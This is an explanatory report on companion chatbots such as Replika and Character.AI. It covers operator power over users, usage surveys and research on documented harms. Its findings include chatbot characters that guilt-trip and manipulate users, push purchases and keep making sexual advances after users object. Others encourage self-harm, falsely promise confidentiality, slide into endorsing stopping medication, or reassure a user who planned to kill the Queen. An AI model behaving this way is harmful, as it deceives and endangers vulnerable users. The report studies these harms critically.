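# Companion Chatbots: Early Documented Harms and the Power of Operators over Users

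## What companion chatbots are and what their operators can see and change

A companion chatbot is a chatbot offered or used mainly for an ongoing personal relationship, such as friendship or romance. The user writes or speaks to an artificial character, which replies within seconds at any hour. Well-known products include Replika, which gives each user a character of their own, Character.AI, where users choose among characters that others have made, and Chai. The operator is the company that runs the chatbot, stores the chats and decides how the software behaves. Some people also treat general assistants such as ChatGPT as companions. For that reason, *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) counts any AI system that provides companionship as an AI companion, whatever its designer intended.

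People have confided in chatbots since 1966, when the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. People told it about their private lives even though its method was very simple. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses "ELIZA effect" to mean the tendency to read more understanding or empathy into a program than its mechanisms justify.

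### How a companion app works

A companion chatbot is built on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. The operator's software adds text to every message to give the model a name, a fixed manner and a history with the user, none of which it has on its own.

Part of that text is the persona, a written description of the character. On Character.AI, a character's creator specifies its name, personality and behavioural guidelines, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues explain in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025). Most users don't need to write a persona, since they can choose from celebrities, fictional heroes, mentors, romantic partners and therapists that other people have already created.

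Another part is memory. The model keeps nothing from one message to the next, so the software saves the conversation and sends the latest messages back to the model, often with short notes about the user's name, job or worries. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software drops or summarizes older material. Operators can therefore charge for better memory.

When the user sends a message, the software combines it with the persona, the saved notes and the recent conversation into one long text. The model continues that text with a reply in the character's voice. Some operators generate several candidate replies and use a reward model, a second model that scores them, to pick the one to show. A filter then checks the exchange for content that the operator forbids, and may block the reply or display a helpline number. Filters can also leave a record about the user.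 Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that Character.AI held internal risk scores for users it had flagged. Character.AI also stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

The operator's choices are easier to see in the interface around the model. Hengesbach and Winters (2026), in *No license required*, a report for two US consumer organisations, describe a Character.AI screen that looks like a text-message thread. Three dots appear before a reply, as if someone were typing. The messages have no timestamps, and the company sends emails that prompt users to resume a conversation.

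Companion chatbot operators make money from subscriptions and advertising. Character.AI is free to use, with a paid tier called c.ai+ that offers better memory and removes pop-up ads. Both sources of income give operators reason to care about engagement (how much people use the product) and retention (the share of users who are still there after a set time). But more use doesn't always mean more profit, because every reply uses computing power, which the operator has to pay for. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, used the company's court filing to describe very high running costs, little revenue and large legal bills. In Koebler's reading, the company had made its product worse to save money and still could not cover its costs.

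### How many people use them

Estimates of chatbot use vary a good deal with the question asked. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults. About half used chatbots, and one in ten used them for emotional support (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). The figure for companionship was 4%, according to The Next Web (2026). The share who get emotional support from chatbots rises to one in five among adults under 30 (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

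In a survey from May 2026, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center classed 27% of US adult internet users as "AI companion users", a much larger share than Pew's 4% (*The Rise of AI Companions*, 2026). The group included anyone who had used a chatbot in the previous six months for at least one of seven purposes. One of these was amusement, which two-thirds of the group named. Only 20% of the group used AI when lonely, and 9% used it for romantic chat. Those who used it when lonely make up about 5% of online adults, which is close to Pew's figure, so the gap between the surveys comes mostly from how they define companionship.

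The Elon figures also suggest that much companion use happens outside the specialised apps. Of the companion users, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. Nearly a third considered their chatbot a friend, and about half agreed that talking to AI helped them feel better when stressed or upset.

Estimates for teenagers vary even more. Knox and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by the child-safety group Common Sense Media that 52% of US teenagers interact with AI companions at least a few times a month. Pew got lower numbers when it asked teenagers what they used AI for. Silberling's *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (2026) reports that 16% used it for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

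Character.AI has reported more than 20 million monthly active users, a figure that Hengesbach and Winters cited in January 2026. In November 2026 the Illinois Attorney General, in *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), put the number of US accounts at more than 21 million, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The number of accounts can exceed the number of users because one person can open several and abandon them all. The figure for minors may also be inaccurate because a child can enter a false age.

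People's own descriptions of their use are not fully reliable either. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI, and only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason. Yet 51.0% used words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" to describe the relationship in free text. Of the 237 participants who also shared their chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companionship. A single conversation is weak evidence, and some of these conversations were romantic fiction that the user may have enjoyed as a story. Still, a survey that asks only for a person's main reason will probably miss a lot of companionship use.

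### The user, the character and the company

A companion app involves a user, a character and the company that runs the app. The user talks only to the character, which is a persona plus the output of a model. The character has no legal duties and no means of keeping a promise. The company receives every message and sets the terms, but it does not appear in the conversation, and most users encounter it only through the conditions shown when they sign up.

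Hengesbach and Winters posed as a patient in long conversations with five popular "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters on Character.AI, and asked each whether it would share what they said. All five replies contained assurances of confidentiality. One read: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The company's terms gave it the right to "distribute… commercialize and otherwise use" whatever users submitted, and in 2026 it put its stored chats up for sale. A line at the bottom of the screen warned that everything said was fiction, but a user could reasonably take that to cover the character's life story and not the privacy of what they disclosed. In the Elon survey, 39% of companion users had told AI things they would not tell other people, and 31% had a lot of trust or complete trust that their conversations were private.

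Emotional dependence is a harm in which excessive attachment makes a person continue a relationship despite distress or harm from it. An example would be a student who loses sleep to nightly chats, has stopped seeing friends, and wants to quit but keeps going back. Fondness alone is not dependence. The 24% of Elon's companion users who said they would miss these conversations a lot were reporting attachment, and some of them may be better off for it.

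Manipulation is influence that works through guilt, fear or other pressure instead of reasons the person could weigh. Suppose a user tells a companion chatbot that it is time for bed. If the chatbot replies that its character will be frightened alone, it is manipulating the user through guilt. Reminding the user that they had planned to practise Spanish tonight is not manipulation, because it gives a reason they can accept or dismiss. Influence can meet this definition whether or not anyone intended it.

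The other terms describe the relationship between user and company. Information asymmetry means the operator has information about the product and its effects that users and outsiders cannot see, such as the internal risk scores at Character.AI. Control asymmetry means the operator can change, restrict, price, sell or end the chatbot, and the user cannot prevent it. In 2025, for instance, Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters, as Giella recounts in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (2026). The company cited safety, and many of its critics had wanted restrictions, so such control can protect users as well as hurt them. Together, the two asymmetries make up the power asymmetry between operator and user.

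An email provider has similar power over its customers, but a companion app's customers may lose a confidant when the product changes.

### Who can see and change what

The table sets out the usual position for five things that matter in the documented cases. Details differ between apps.

| | Who can see it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | The operator sees the logs of all users. Each user sees only their own. | The operator decides how to store and use them, within the law. A user can export a copy or delete the account where the app allows it. |
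| Engagement figures | The operator sees them for every user and character. A user sees at most their own. | The operator can raise or lower them by redesigning the product. A user can only use the app more or less. |
| A/B test results | The operator alone, unless it publishes them. | The operator chooses what to test and which version to keep. A user does not choose a group. |
| Model version | The operator. A user may notice a new tone without learning the cause. | The operator. Some apps let users choose among the versions on offer. |
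| The character's continued existence | The operator knows its own plans and finances. A user depends on announcements. | The operator can remove a character or close the service. A user can delete a character they made, but cannot keep one running. |

In an A/B test, an operator randomly assigns users to different versions of a chatbot and compares their behaviour. For example, an operator could show half its users a plain goodbye and the other half a plea to stay, and learn within days which group came back more often. Random assignment makes this much better evidence of cause and effect than a survey. But the test shows effects only on what the operator measures, so a test that counts messages and not distress will not show whether the plea hurt anyone.

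When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, it told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that they could export their data or delete their accounts, and that it would wind the platform down if no suitable bid arrived. An export preserves the text of the conversations but not the character, because the model that wrote the replies stays with the company, and the same persona on another model will write differently. Knox and colleagues list vulnerability to a product's closure among the potentially harmful traits of AI companions.

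Outside pressure can also lead an operator to remove a character. According to a complaint by the Kentucky Attorney General, Disney demanded that Character.AI remove all Disney characters, alleging harm to children and its own reputation. Users who had grown attached to those characters had no part in the dispute.

### Why outsiders see so little

A companion chatbot's reply exists in one user's account, whereas everyone can read a public post. Journalists can link to a post, researchers can collect thousands of them, and regulators can check whether the platform took one down. An outsider who sends a companion the same message as a user will probably get a different answer, because the reply also depends on the persona, the saved memories, everything the user wrote before and chance in the choice of words.

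The problem gets worse in longer conversations. In one of Hengesbach and Winters's test conversations, about stopping an antidepressant, the reply to the 68th message still recommended a doctor's guidance. Twenty-nine messages later the chatbot produced a plan for reducing the dose, and after 18 more it wrote, "Forget the professional advice for a moment." A tester who stopped after ten messages would have concluded that the chatbot was cautious. Two of the five characters tested ended up supporting the plan to come off the drug, but five conversations cannot establish how often this happens to real users, which only the operator has enough logs to count.

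Researchers can ask users to donate their chats, as Zhang and colleagues did, but about four in five of their participants donated none. Users who donate may well differ from those who do not, since people with the most painful or embarrassing conversations have the most reason to keep them private.

Users cannot tell by reading their entire chat log whether a chatbot's behaviour was a deliberate design choice or an accident of the model. For example, a character's replies might turn clingy whenever the user wants to leave. The operator may have written an instruction to that effect, or the stranger who made the character may have described it as jealous. The model may have picked up the pattern from romance fiction in its training text, or training may have favoured such replies because they kept people talking. Any of these causes can produce the same reply. Knox and colleagues list similar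 possible causes, including training data, commercial incentives and the choice of what to optimise. They note that the developers of XiaoIce, a companion chatbot, explicitly optimised it for engagement, but they present most of their causal links as hypotheses for others to test.

Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree, raises the same difficulty. People often rate agreeable answers as better and more trustworthy, so a model that learns from users' ratings can become sycophantic without anyone intending it. An operator might also notice the sycophancy and leave it because it helps business. Hengesbach and Winters conclude that the incentives favour models that are intentionally sycophantic at worst and untested for sycophancy at best. Some experts call sycophancy a dark pattern, a design feature that steers users into acting against their own interests or intentions. The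 operator holds the instructions, training records and test results that could show whether it made its chatbot sycophantic on purpose.

### How harm has come to light

The public has learned about companion chatbots from six main sources, which differ in what they can establish. The earliest is users' posts on forums. These describe real use in people's own words, but someone with an ordinary experience has little reason to write one. Judging all users by these posts would be selection bias, the error of generalizing to a whole group from members who are in the sample for a reason related to the question. Posts can establish that a problem exists, but they are weak evidence of how common it is.

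Outside audits, in which researchers or consumer groups open accounts and record the chatbot's replies, give firmer evidence of what a product does. But the user in these conversations is usually invented, so an audit cannot measure harm to real users.

Lawsuits can make a real person's chat log public, often from a family's own device. A complaint contains allegations that a court has not yet tested. If the case continues to discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, the gap between what the operator knows and what others know can narrow. But the case may settle before then, or the documents may stay under seal.

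Leaks can reveal what staff knew and discussed, but the leaker chooses what to include. Within their own jurisdiction, regulators can order a company to answer questions or change its practices, though they often do so confidentially.

Finally, the companies themselves publish research papers and blog posts. These contain some of the best evidence available, because an operator can draw on millions of conversations and on randomised tests that no outsider could run. But the operator also decides which results to publish, and readers can rarely find out about the rest.

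## What Replika users reported, 2017 to 2023

Posts and reviews by Replika users are among the earliest public evidence of harm from a companion chatbot. Luka, Inc. released the app in 2017, and by 2022 it had over 10 million users. Users could give their chatbot a name and gender and treat it as a friend, a mentor or a romantic partner. In its listing in Apple's app store, Luka promised "no judgment, drama, or social anxiety" and said that Replika "genuinely cares about you" (quoted in Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, *Too human and not human enough*, 2022).

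### Benefits in the early studies

The first study of what Replika did for its users, *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts* (Ta, Griffith and colleagues, 2020), found mostly benefits. The researchers downloaded 4,434 Google Play reviews and kept the 1,854 that mentioned some form of social support. Of these, 77% described companionship and 45% described emotional support, such as compliments or the relief of confiding in something that would not judge them. Fewer reviewers said they had received useful advice or liked how Replika's questions made them reflect on themselves. Bad experiences appeared in 100 reviews (5.4%), mostly involving nonsensical messages or replies so lifelike that the reviewer found them creepy.

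The same team recruited 66 users through Facebook, Reddit and similar sites and surveyed them in spring 2019. A 57-year-old woman wrote, "I blossomed after I met my Replika", and added that people who knew nothing about the app had noticed the change. A 48-year-old woman said she felt less anxious and had started driving in town traffic. Of the 66 users, 23 reported no impact or were unsure whether there had been any.

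For *My Chatbot Companion* (2021), Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had formed a friendship with Replika. Most had started out of curiosity and confided more as they came to trust it. Some later talked to it less often but still valued the relationship. The interviewees believed it had improved their wellbeing, though its effect on the rest of their social lives was mixed, and some felt a stigma. SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute where Skjuve worked, quotes one user as saying, "Without Replika, I would never have made it through."

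These accounts are good evidence that some people felt better for using Replika, but the researchers chose their material in ways that made harm hard to find. Ta and colleagues excluded 2,580 reviews that did not mention social support, so their 5.4% is the share of bad experiences among people who were mostly writing about being helped. Their survey answers came from two questions, which asked what users liked and whether Replika had affected them. Skjuve and colleagues could not have included anyone who tried the app, disliked it and left.

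Laestadius and colleagues say both teams gathered their data in spring 2019, though Ta and colleagues had begun analysing reviews the previous autumn. Luka later made Replika more immersive, focused it more on mental health and began charging for features that had been free.

### How dependence forms

Laestadius and colleagues looked for harm on r/Replika, a public Reddit forum that had 36,800 members in late 2021. On 14 April 2021, they searched an archive of its posts for words related to mental health, including "therapist", "depressed", "lonely", "panic attack", the names of several diagnoses, and terms for suicide and self-harm. They found 742 posts and excluded six that were duplicates or had lost their content and 154 that were unrelated to mental health. The remaining 582 posts came from 500 usernames and were written between June 2017 and April 2021.

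The team used grounded theory, in which researchers build their categories from the material as they read instead of testing a hypothesis fixed beforehand. Two of them read 90 posts in detail and drew up codes such as "Missing Replika". One then coded every post, and the team met weekly to settle doubtful cases. They found negative experiences in 218 posts and positive ones in 144. Some posts contained both, so at least 220 contained neither.

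In the account they developed from these posts, emotional dependence on Replika starts with a need. Users struggling with loneliness generally wrote that they had been lonely before they downloaded the app, and many had turned to it for help with anxiety or depression.

Replika met that need at least partly for many people. Several users who had been suicidal said it had helped them significantly, and one called it a "lifeline". Few of them mentioned the app's mental health exercises; the companionship helped them. One person acted out hikes and dinners with the character and felt valued in a life they otherwise called "miserable".

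Finally, Replika gave users the impression that it needed them too. Its characters had elaborate stories about their families, illnesses and past relationships. The characters said they felt lonely when the app was closed and, when asked whether they were sentient, gave answers such as "I might be".

This impression led to what Laestadius and colleagues call role-taking, in which users respond to the chatbot's supposed needs and feelings as they would to a human partner's. One user, who worried about becoming "addicted", felt guilty for not talking to Replika enough and imagined her sitting by the phone. Another told their Replika they were going to delete it, and it "began to cry". They deleted it anyway and then asked the forum how to cope with the guilt. Laestadius and colleagues think dependence on Replika resembles a bad relationship more than it resembles other kinds of excessive technology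 use, because people who spend too long on social media do not usually worry that the website will be hurt when they log off.

Users could form a relationship with Replika while knowing what it was. One wrote both that "she's not real" and that the two of them "really" loved each other. A notice reminding users that they are talking to software would therefore probably not stop role-taking by itself.

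Laestadius and colleagues acknowledge that most of the posts are snapshots, so they could not follow anyone from loneliness through attachment to distress. They inferred the order of events by combining posts from different people. The concept of emotional dependence is also partly circular, because its definition includes distress or harm, so dependent users suffer by definition. Whether the same insult or software update hurts a person more when they rely on the character is testable. The posts fit that idea, since some users laughed at replies that devastated others.

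Staying with a flawed companion can also be reasonable. A person with nobody else to talk to may get more from Replika than they lose, and Laestadius and colleagues warn against considering the harms apart from the benefits to people who have no alternative.

### Bad replies, apparent needs and company decisions

Laestadius and colleagues trace the distress in the posts to three sources. The most obvious was Replika's inappropriate replies to people in trouble. Users described the chatbot calling them boring during a crisis, or changing the subject when they explained their worries. In the worst screenshots, it agreed that a user should hurt or kill themselves. One person wrote that they "needed" Replika's help because they were about to harm themselves and had no "real people" to talk to, and that its replies were making things worse. Another, who had been looking for a girlfriend, described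 a character that switched between affection and threats, then said it no longer loved them and was talking to other people.

The characters' apparent needs also distressed users. Users called their Replikas "clingy" and "toxic", and some compared them to an abusive partner. Some characters claimed to be depressed or suicidal, and users tried to look after them. One user did everything they could to help and to "let her know she is loved".

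Many users had noticed that Replika mirrored what they told it, so people with depression worried that they had passed it on to the chatbot. One felt "extreme guilt" for "raising" a depressed Replika but could not delete it, because it was their best friend. Users' messages did affect the replies, since a gloomy conversation tends to lead to gloomy answers. But someone who came for support could end up caring for a chatbot that only seemed depressed.

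Luka's own decisions also distressed users. Distraught posts increased whenever the company released a significant update. New therapy scripts made some characters sound like counsellors, and one lonely user felt they had lost a friend. The greatest disruption came in late 2020, when, according to users, Luka moved many free features into a paid subscription called Replika Pro. Some people who could not afford it wrote about self-harm and suicide. One user accused the developers of killing and "lobotomizing" the friends of lonely and depressed people. Other users accepted that the company needed revenue.

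These posts show both parts of the power asymmetry. Users could not refuse an update, and they often did not know one had happened. One person thought a change in tone meant that "even their Replika" hated them, until they learned from other people's forum posts that an update had caused it.

### A taxonomy of harmful replies

Screenshots are better evidence of what Replika wrote than users' descriptions from memory. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses screenshots that users posted on r/Replika from March 2017 to March 2023. The researchers, a different team from the one that surveyed Character.AI users, downloaded the posts and extracted the text of the attached images with character-recognition software. They obtained 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 users, along with the post that accompanied each excerpt.

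Two researchers read 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts and settled on 13 types of harmful behaviour in six categories. They then had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o classify the rest. Of all the excerpts, 10,371 (29.3%) counted as harmful, under a broad definition that covered any excerpt in which users reported harm or were upset, or which the researchers thought could lead to harm. The table uses the paper's detailed breakdown, which adds up to a slightly lower total of 10,314.

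| Category | Excerpts | Share of harmful excerpts | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 3,539 | 34.3% | Sexual misconduct (1,678), antisocial behaviour (1,036), physical aggression (825) |
| Relational transgression | 2,676 | 25.9% | Disregard (1,358), control (639), manipulation (365), infidelity (314) |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 1,931 | 18.7% | False or misleading claims about the world or about the chatbot itself |
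| Verbal abuse and hate | 972 | 9.4% | Verbal abuse (658), biased opinions (314) |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 772 | 7.4% | Substance abuse (468), self-harm and suicide (304) |
| Privacy violations | 424 | 4.1% | Messages that breached the user's privacy or implied that the chatbot was doing so |

Relational transgression means breaking the rules that people expect a friend or partner to follow. This category most distinguishes companion chatbots from other software, because people don't expect loyalty from software such as search engines. In one excerpt, a user wrote that their daughter was being bullied, and Replika replied with a remark about going back to work on Monday. Another user asked whether to leave work early, and the chatbot told them to, "because you want to spend more time with me". The manipulation type includes attempts to make users feel guilty, for instance through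 jealousy about their human relationships, and pressure to buy things. Some characters asked for outfits and jewellery, which cost virtual coins in Replika's store.

The overall figure of 29.3% is probably too high even as a description of these screenshots. The two researchers found harmful behaviour in 454 of their 2,000 excerpts, or 22.7%. A random sample of that size should come within about two percentage points of the true share, so GPT-4o seems to have flagged many excerpts that human readers would not have. At the human readers' rate, the total would be about 8,000. The team checked the model against their own coding and agreement was acceptable, with a score of 0.66 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but a model can agree with people on most excerpts and still flag too many as harmful.

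The count also gives equal weight to very different replies, such as a claim that the French Open is a golf tournament and a reply that encourages suicide. Some users provoked the behaviour they posted. In one popular challenge on the forum, people gave their characters imaginary guns or knives to see what the characters would do. A violent answer is still evidence of how the software behaves, but a user who tried to get one is in a different position from a user who wanted comfort.

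Zhang and colleagues classify the chatbot's role by who started the harmful behaviour and how directly the chatbot took part. The chatbot is a perpetrator when it starts the behaviour and carries it out, for example by insulting a user without provocation. It is an instigator when it introduces something harmful and encourages the user to do it or makes it seem normal, as when Replika said that it liked to smoke and had always thought smoking was cool. It is a facilitator when the user starts the behaviour and the chatbot joins in or offers help. When one user wanted to drink excessively, Replika replied, "It would be my pleasure to help you." It is an enabler when it approves of what the user has started or fails to object. When a user praised the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler, Replika wrote, "I love him too."

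These roles are meant to help assign responsibility and choose a remedy. If a chatbot insults people unprompted, its developers should look at the training data and the model. If it goes along with a user's plan to harm themselves, the developers need a way to detect such conversations and step in. But the paper doesn't report how often each of the four roles occurred, and a screenshot is weak evidence of who started something, because the user chose where it begins and weeks of earlier conversation may have shaped the reply. Some forum members also suspected, though only Luka could check, that "toxic users" had trained "toxicbots". If so, strangers had partly shaped how a user's character behaved.

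### Sexual advances in app-store reviews

Sexual misconduct, the most common type of harassment in the screenshots, was also a recurring complaint in Google's app store. For *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (2025), Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi collected 154,315 English-language reviews of Replika from September 2017 to October 2023. After removing very short and very long reviews, they used software to select the 35,105 with a negative tone. They then used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to find 1,040 apparent complaints about unwanted sexual behaviour. They read all of these and rejected 240 as mistakes, leaving 800.

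Of the 800 reviews, 177 said the chatbot kept making advances after the user had objected. Another 106 described unwanted photo exchanges, in which Replika sent sexual pictures or asked for photos of the user. In 79, the behaviour began early in the conversation, sometimes in the first few messages. The largest group, 317 reviews, gave too little detail to classify further. Twenty-one reviewers identified themselves as minors. One of them, who was in elementary school, wrote that the chatbot had started flirting and calling the two of them a couple.

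Some reviewers reported serious distress. One described panic attacks and sleepless nights. Another had downloaded Replika to help with anxiety and was crying while writing the review. The character frightened several people by claiming to be watching through the phone's camera. Namvarpour and colleagues think the model made these claims up, but some users took them as proof of spying or concluded that a human employee was typing the replies.

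A further 93 complaints were about sales tactics. Reviewers described receiving a blurred but recognisably sexual picture, followed by an invitation to subscribe. One reported getting such an offer at the seventh message because the character "missed me". If these descriptions are accurate, they are stronger evidence of a deliberate choice than flirtatious messages would be, because a model can produce flirtatious messages that nobody intended, but somebody has to build a blurred image that leads to a payment screen. The descriptions do not show that Luka meant to send these offers to people who had asked for a friend.

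The timing of complaints also suggests that product decisions mattered. Namvarpour and colleagues compared the complaints with a list of updates compiled by users and with statements from Luka, including a Reddit post by its chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda. In March 2020 Replika started generating replies with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and complaints rose as newer models replaced scripted answers. Around September 2022 Luka let characters send selfies, though at first only female characters could send erotic ones. In December it extended these to male characters, and complaints peaked at 2.97% of that month's reviews. (The paper's text dates the peak to December 2023, but its data end two months earlier, and its timeline points to December 2022.) Complaints fell after Luka removed erotic role play in February 2023. Other things also changed over this period, including press coverage,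 so the timing doesn't prove that product decisions were the cause.

The figure of 800 may well be too low for these reviews. The researchers did not read most of the negative reviews that GPT-3.5 did not select. To save money, they also removed every review longer than 68 tokens (words or parts of words), and longer reviews are often more detailed.

Luka has responded only briefly in public. According to Live Science's *Replika AI chatbot is sexually harassing users, including minors, new study claims*, Replika did not respond to a request for comment. On its website, the company tells users they can "teach" the chatbot to behave by downvoting bad replies and choosing a relationship style such as friend or mentor. The company also says it filters harmful material out of its training data.

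But 85 of the complaints were about these controls failing. One reviewer had chosen the "brother" setting to prevent advances and received them anyway. Another kept downvoting the chatbot's attempts to start a relationship, without effect. Namvarpour told Live Science that moderating a chatbot is the developer's job and should not fall to people who come to it for emotional safety.

### The chats of Jaswant Singh Chail

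On 25 December 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and told an officer that he was there to kill the Queen. His chats with a Replika character called Sarai became public through the criminal case against him. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) sets out what Chail and the chatbot wrote and how three psychiatrists interpreted it.

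Chail told a psychiatrist that he had conceived the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre of Indians by British troops at Amritsar. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December. Three days later he told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. Gizmodo reported that the prosecutor read out one of the chatbot's replies to this: "I'm impressed, you're different from the others." On 17 December he wrote that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. On 22 December he asked whether he could act earlier than planned, and the chatbot reassured him that he could.

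But on 11 December, when Chail wrote that he would probably die, Sarai answered that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve the chatbot told him that it would never let him die the next day, but also agreed that they would be united in death. Chail later told police that he gave himself up because he remembered the message about living, and Hilliard accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan.

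The psychiatrists disagreed about Chail's illness but largely agreed about the chatbot, Sarai. Dr Brown, who was treating him, thought his loneliness and suicidal state had made him particularly vulnerable to the encouragement Sarai appeared to give. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, did not believe Chail was psychotic and noted that he could still recognise Sarai as an AI, but thought its supportive programming might have reinforced his intentions. Hilliard concluded that Chail had become psychotic by the day of the offence, but that the idea of killing the Queen came before the illness. He sentenced Chail to nine years' custody, starting with treatment in a secure hospital.

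Replika therefore gave Chail neither the idea nor the weapon. Nobody can tell from this record whether its replies made the attack more likely, because the character encouraged him but also, by his own account, stopped him. The record does show that the chatbot responded with affection and reassurance when he repeatedly said he intended to kill. According to Fortune (2023), Chail had told nobody else about his plan, so no friend or relative could intervene. He also had good reason not to post screenshots of the messages, so without a prosecution the public would probably never have learned of them.

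### What public posts can establish

Public posts cannot show how many Replika users came to harm. The 36,800 members of r/Replika in late 2021 were less than 0.4% of the app's over 10 million users, even if every member had a Replika account. The 500 usernames in Laestadius and colleagues' sample were about one user in 20,000. The sample also has selection bias, because people chose whether to post and the search then picked out posts containing words mostly connected with distress.

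The 218 negative posts cannot be used to determine a rate of harm among all users. The rate would be about 0.002% if no other user had a bad experience, and about 37% if all users were like the people who wrote the 582 posts. Users who did not post could even be worse off than those who did, since someone who was badly hurt may have left.

The other studies have the same difficulty, as a comparison of their headline figures shows.

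| Study | What the researchers counted | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ta and colleagues | Reviews describing bad experiences | 5.4% | 1,854 reviews that mentioned social support |
| Laestadius and colleagues | Posts describing negative experiences | 37% | 582 posts about mental health |
| Zhang and colleagues | Excerpts with harmful behaviour by Replika | 29.3% | 35,390 excerpts from screenshots that users chose to share |
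| Namvarpour and colleagues | Complaints of sexual harassment | 0.5% | 154,315 app-store reviews |

None of these figures is a share of Replika's users. The researchers' own university, Drexel, misread one that way in its press release *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?*, which said that "22% of users experienced" persistent disregard for their boundaries. The 22% is 177 of the 800 complaints. Those 177 are about 0.1% of the reviews the team collected, and those reviews cover only the users who wrote one.

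The table also helps explain why the early studies were so much more positive. Two studies used Google Play reviews, but Ta and colleagues kept those that mentioned support, while Namvarpour and colleagues kept those that were negative. Changes to Replika explain only part of the difference, because the harassment complaints go back to its first appearance in the store in 2017. The two forum studies are not fully independent, because they drew on the same forum and the period that Laestadius and colleagues covered falls entirely within the six years that Zhang and colleagues collected.

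Evidence of benefit needs the same caution. Kuyda promoted a later study reporting that Replika had made people feel better and helped prevent suicide. A user on r/Replika replied that this might have been true in 2021, before the changes, but that the app was now "mentally and emotionally abusive", according to 404 Media. The forum also contained several screenshots of Replikas encouraging suicide. With millions of users, the app may well have helped some people through a crisis and made things worse for others.

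Although users' posts don't show how common a behaviour was, their screenshots show that the software could produce certain replies. Any one screenshot may be staged or misleadingly cropped, but fakery is unlikely to explain thousands from different accounts, especially when app-store reviewers describe the same behaviour. Posts also show how users understood what happened to them. A user could explain in a post that they opened Replika every night because they felt guilty about leaving it alone, while usage figures would have shown only that they opened it.

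Even a rare problem can matter. If one in a thousand of Replika's users had a seriously harmful experience, that would be 10,000 people. The complaints were public, so Luka could read them. Kuyda posted on Reddit about the app's language models, so at least one senior person at the company was in contact with users there.

Users' posts are weakest as evidence of cause and effect. Many of these users were lonely or depressed before they downloaded Replika, and nobody knows how they would have felt without it. Randomized controlled trials are a better way to find out. Luka already had much of the data needed to measure how often things went wrong. For example, it could have counted how many people set their character to "friend", received a sexual message and voted it down.

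## Replika's removal of erotic role play in February 2023

In early February 2023, Luka stopped Replika's characters from taking part in erotic role play, in which a user and a character write out a sexual scene together. Luka gave no warning to users, many of whom treated their character as a partner. Laestadius and colleagues had already found that company decisions distressed Replika users, but the users' posts were about many different updates over several years. The February change affected many users at once, so researchers could compare what they wrote before and after it.

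### What subscribers had paid for

Replika's paid subscription included erotic role play. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) lists the prices as $19.99 a month, $69.96 a year or $299.99 for life. Subscribers could also make their character a partner or spouse, and roughly half of all users had a romantic relationship with theirs. In July 2023 the company said it had 2 million active users and 500,000 paying subscribers (Kahn, 2023, *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts*).

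Luka and its customers disagreed about what the subscription was for. PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* reported that after the removal the company said it had never intended the app for erotic role play, and that users disputed this. Kuyda, the chief executive, said she had never meant to create an "adult toy" and that only a small portion of people used Replika that way, according to Business Insider (2023). But *Replika your money or your wife* (giovanh, 2023), a personal blog post, quoted a social media commenter who complained that Luka had advertised the feature heavily and removed it "after tons of people bought subscriptions". The app-store complaints about sexual pictures used to sell subscriptions also support the customers' version.

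### The Italian order

Italy's data protection authority, Garante privacy, acted first. Its urgent order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), required Luka to immediately stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. A chatbot has to process what people write to answer them, so in practice Luka had to close the service there. Luka had 20 days to report what it had done, and risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue.

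The authority was mainly concerned about children. Journalists had tested the app and reported replies unsuitable for minors. The authority confirmed that Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender, and did not block people who said they were underage. It also cited app-store reviews that complained about sexual content. The app stores rated Replika for people over 17, but Luka's terms of service admitted teenagers from 13 with a parent's permission. The authority added that an app promising to improve people's mood could pose greater risks to emotionally vulnerable users.

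Its other grounds came from the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, which requires a company to have a legal basis, such as the user's consent or a contract, for each use of personal data. Luka's privacy policy did not make clear which basis the company relied on. A contract could not be the basis for using children's data, because minors in Italy cannot enter into this kind of contract.

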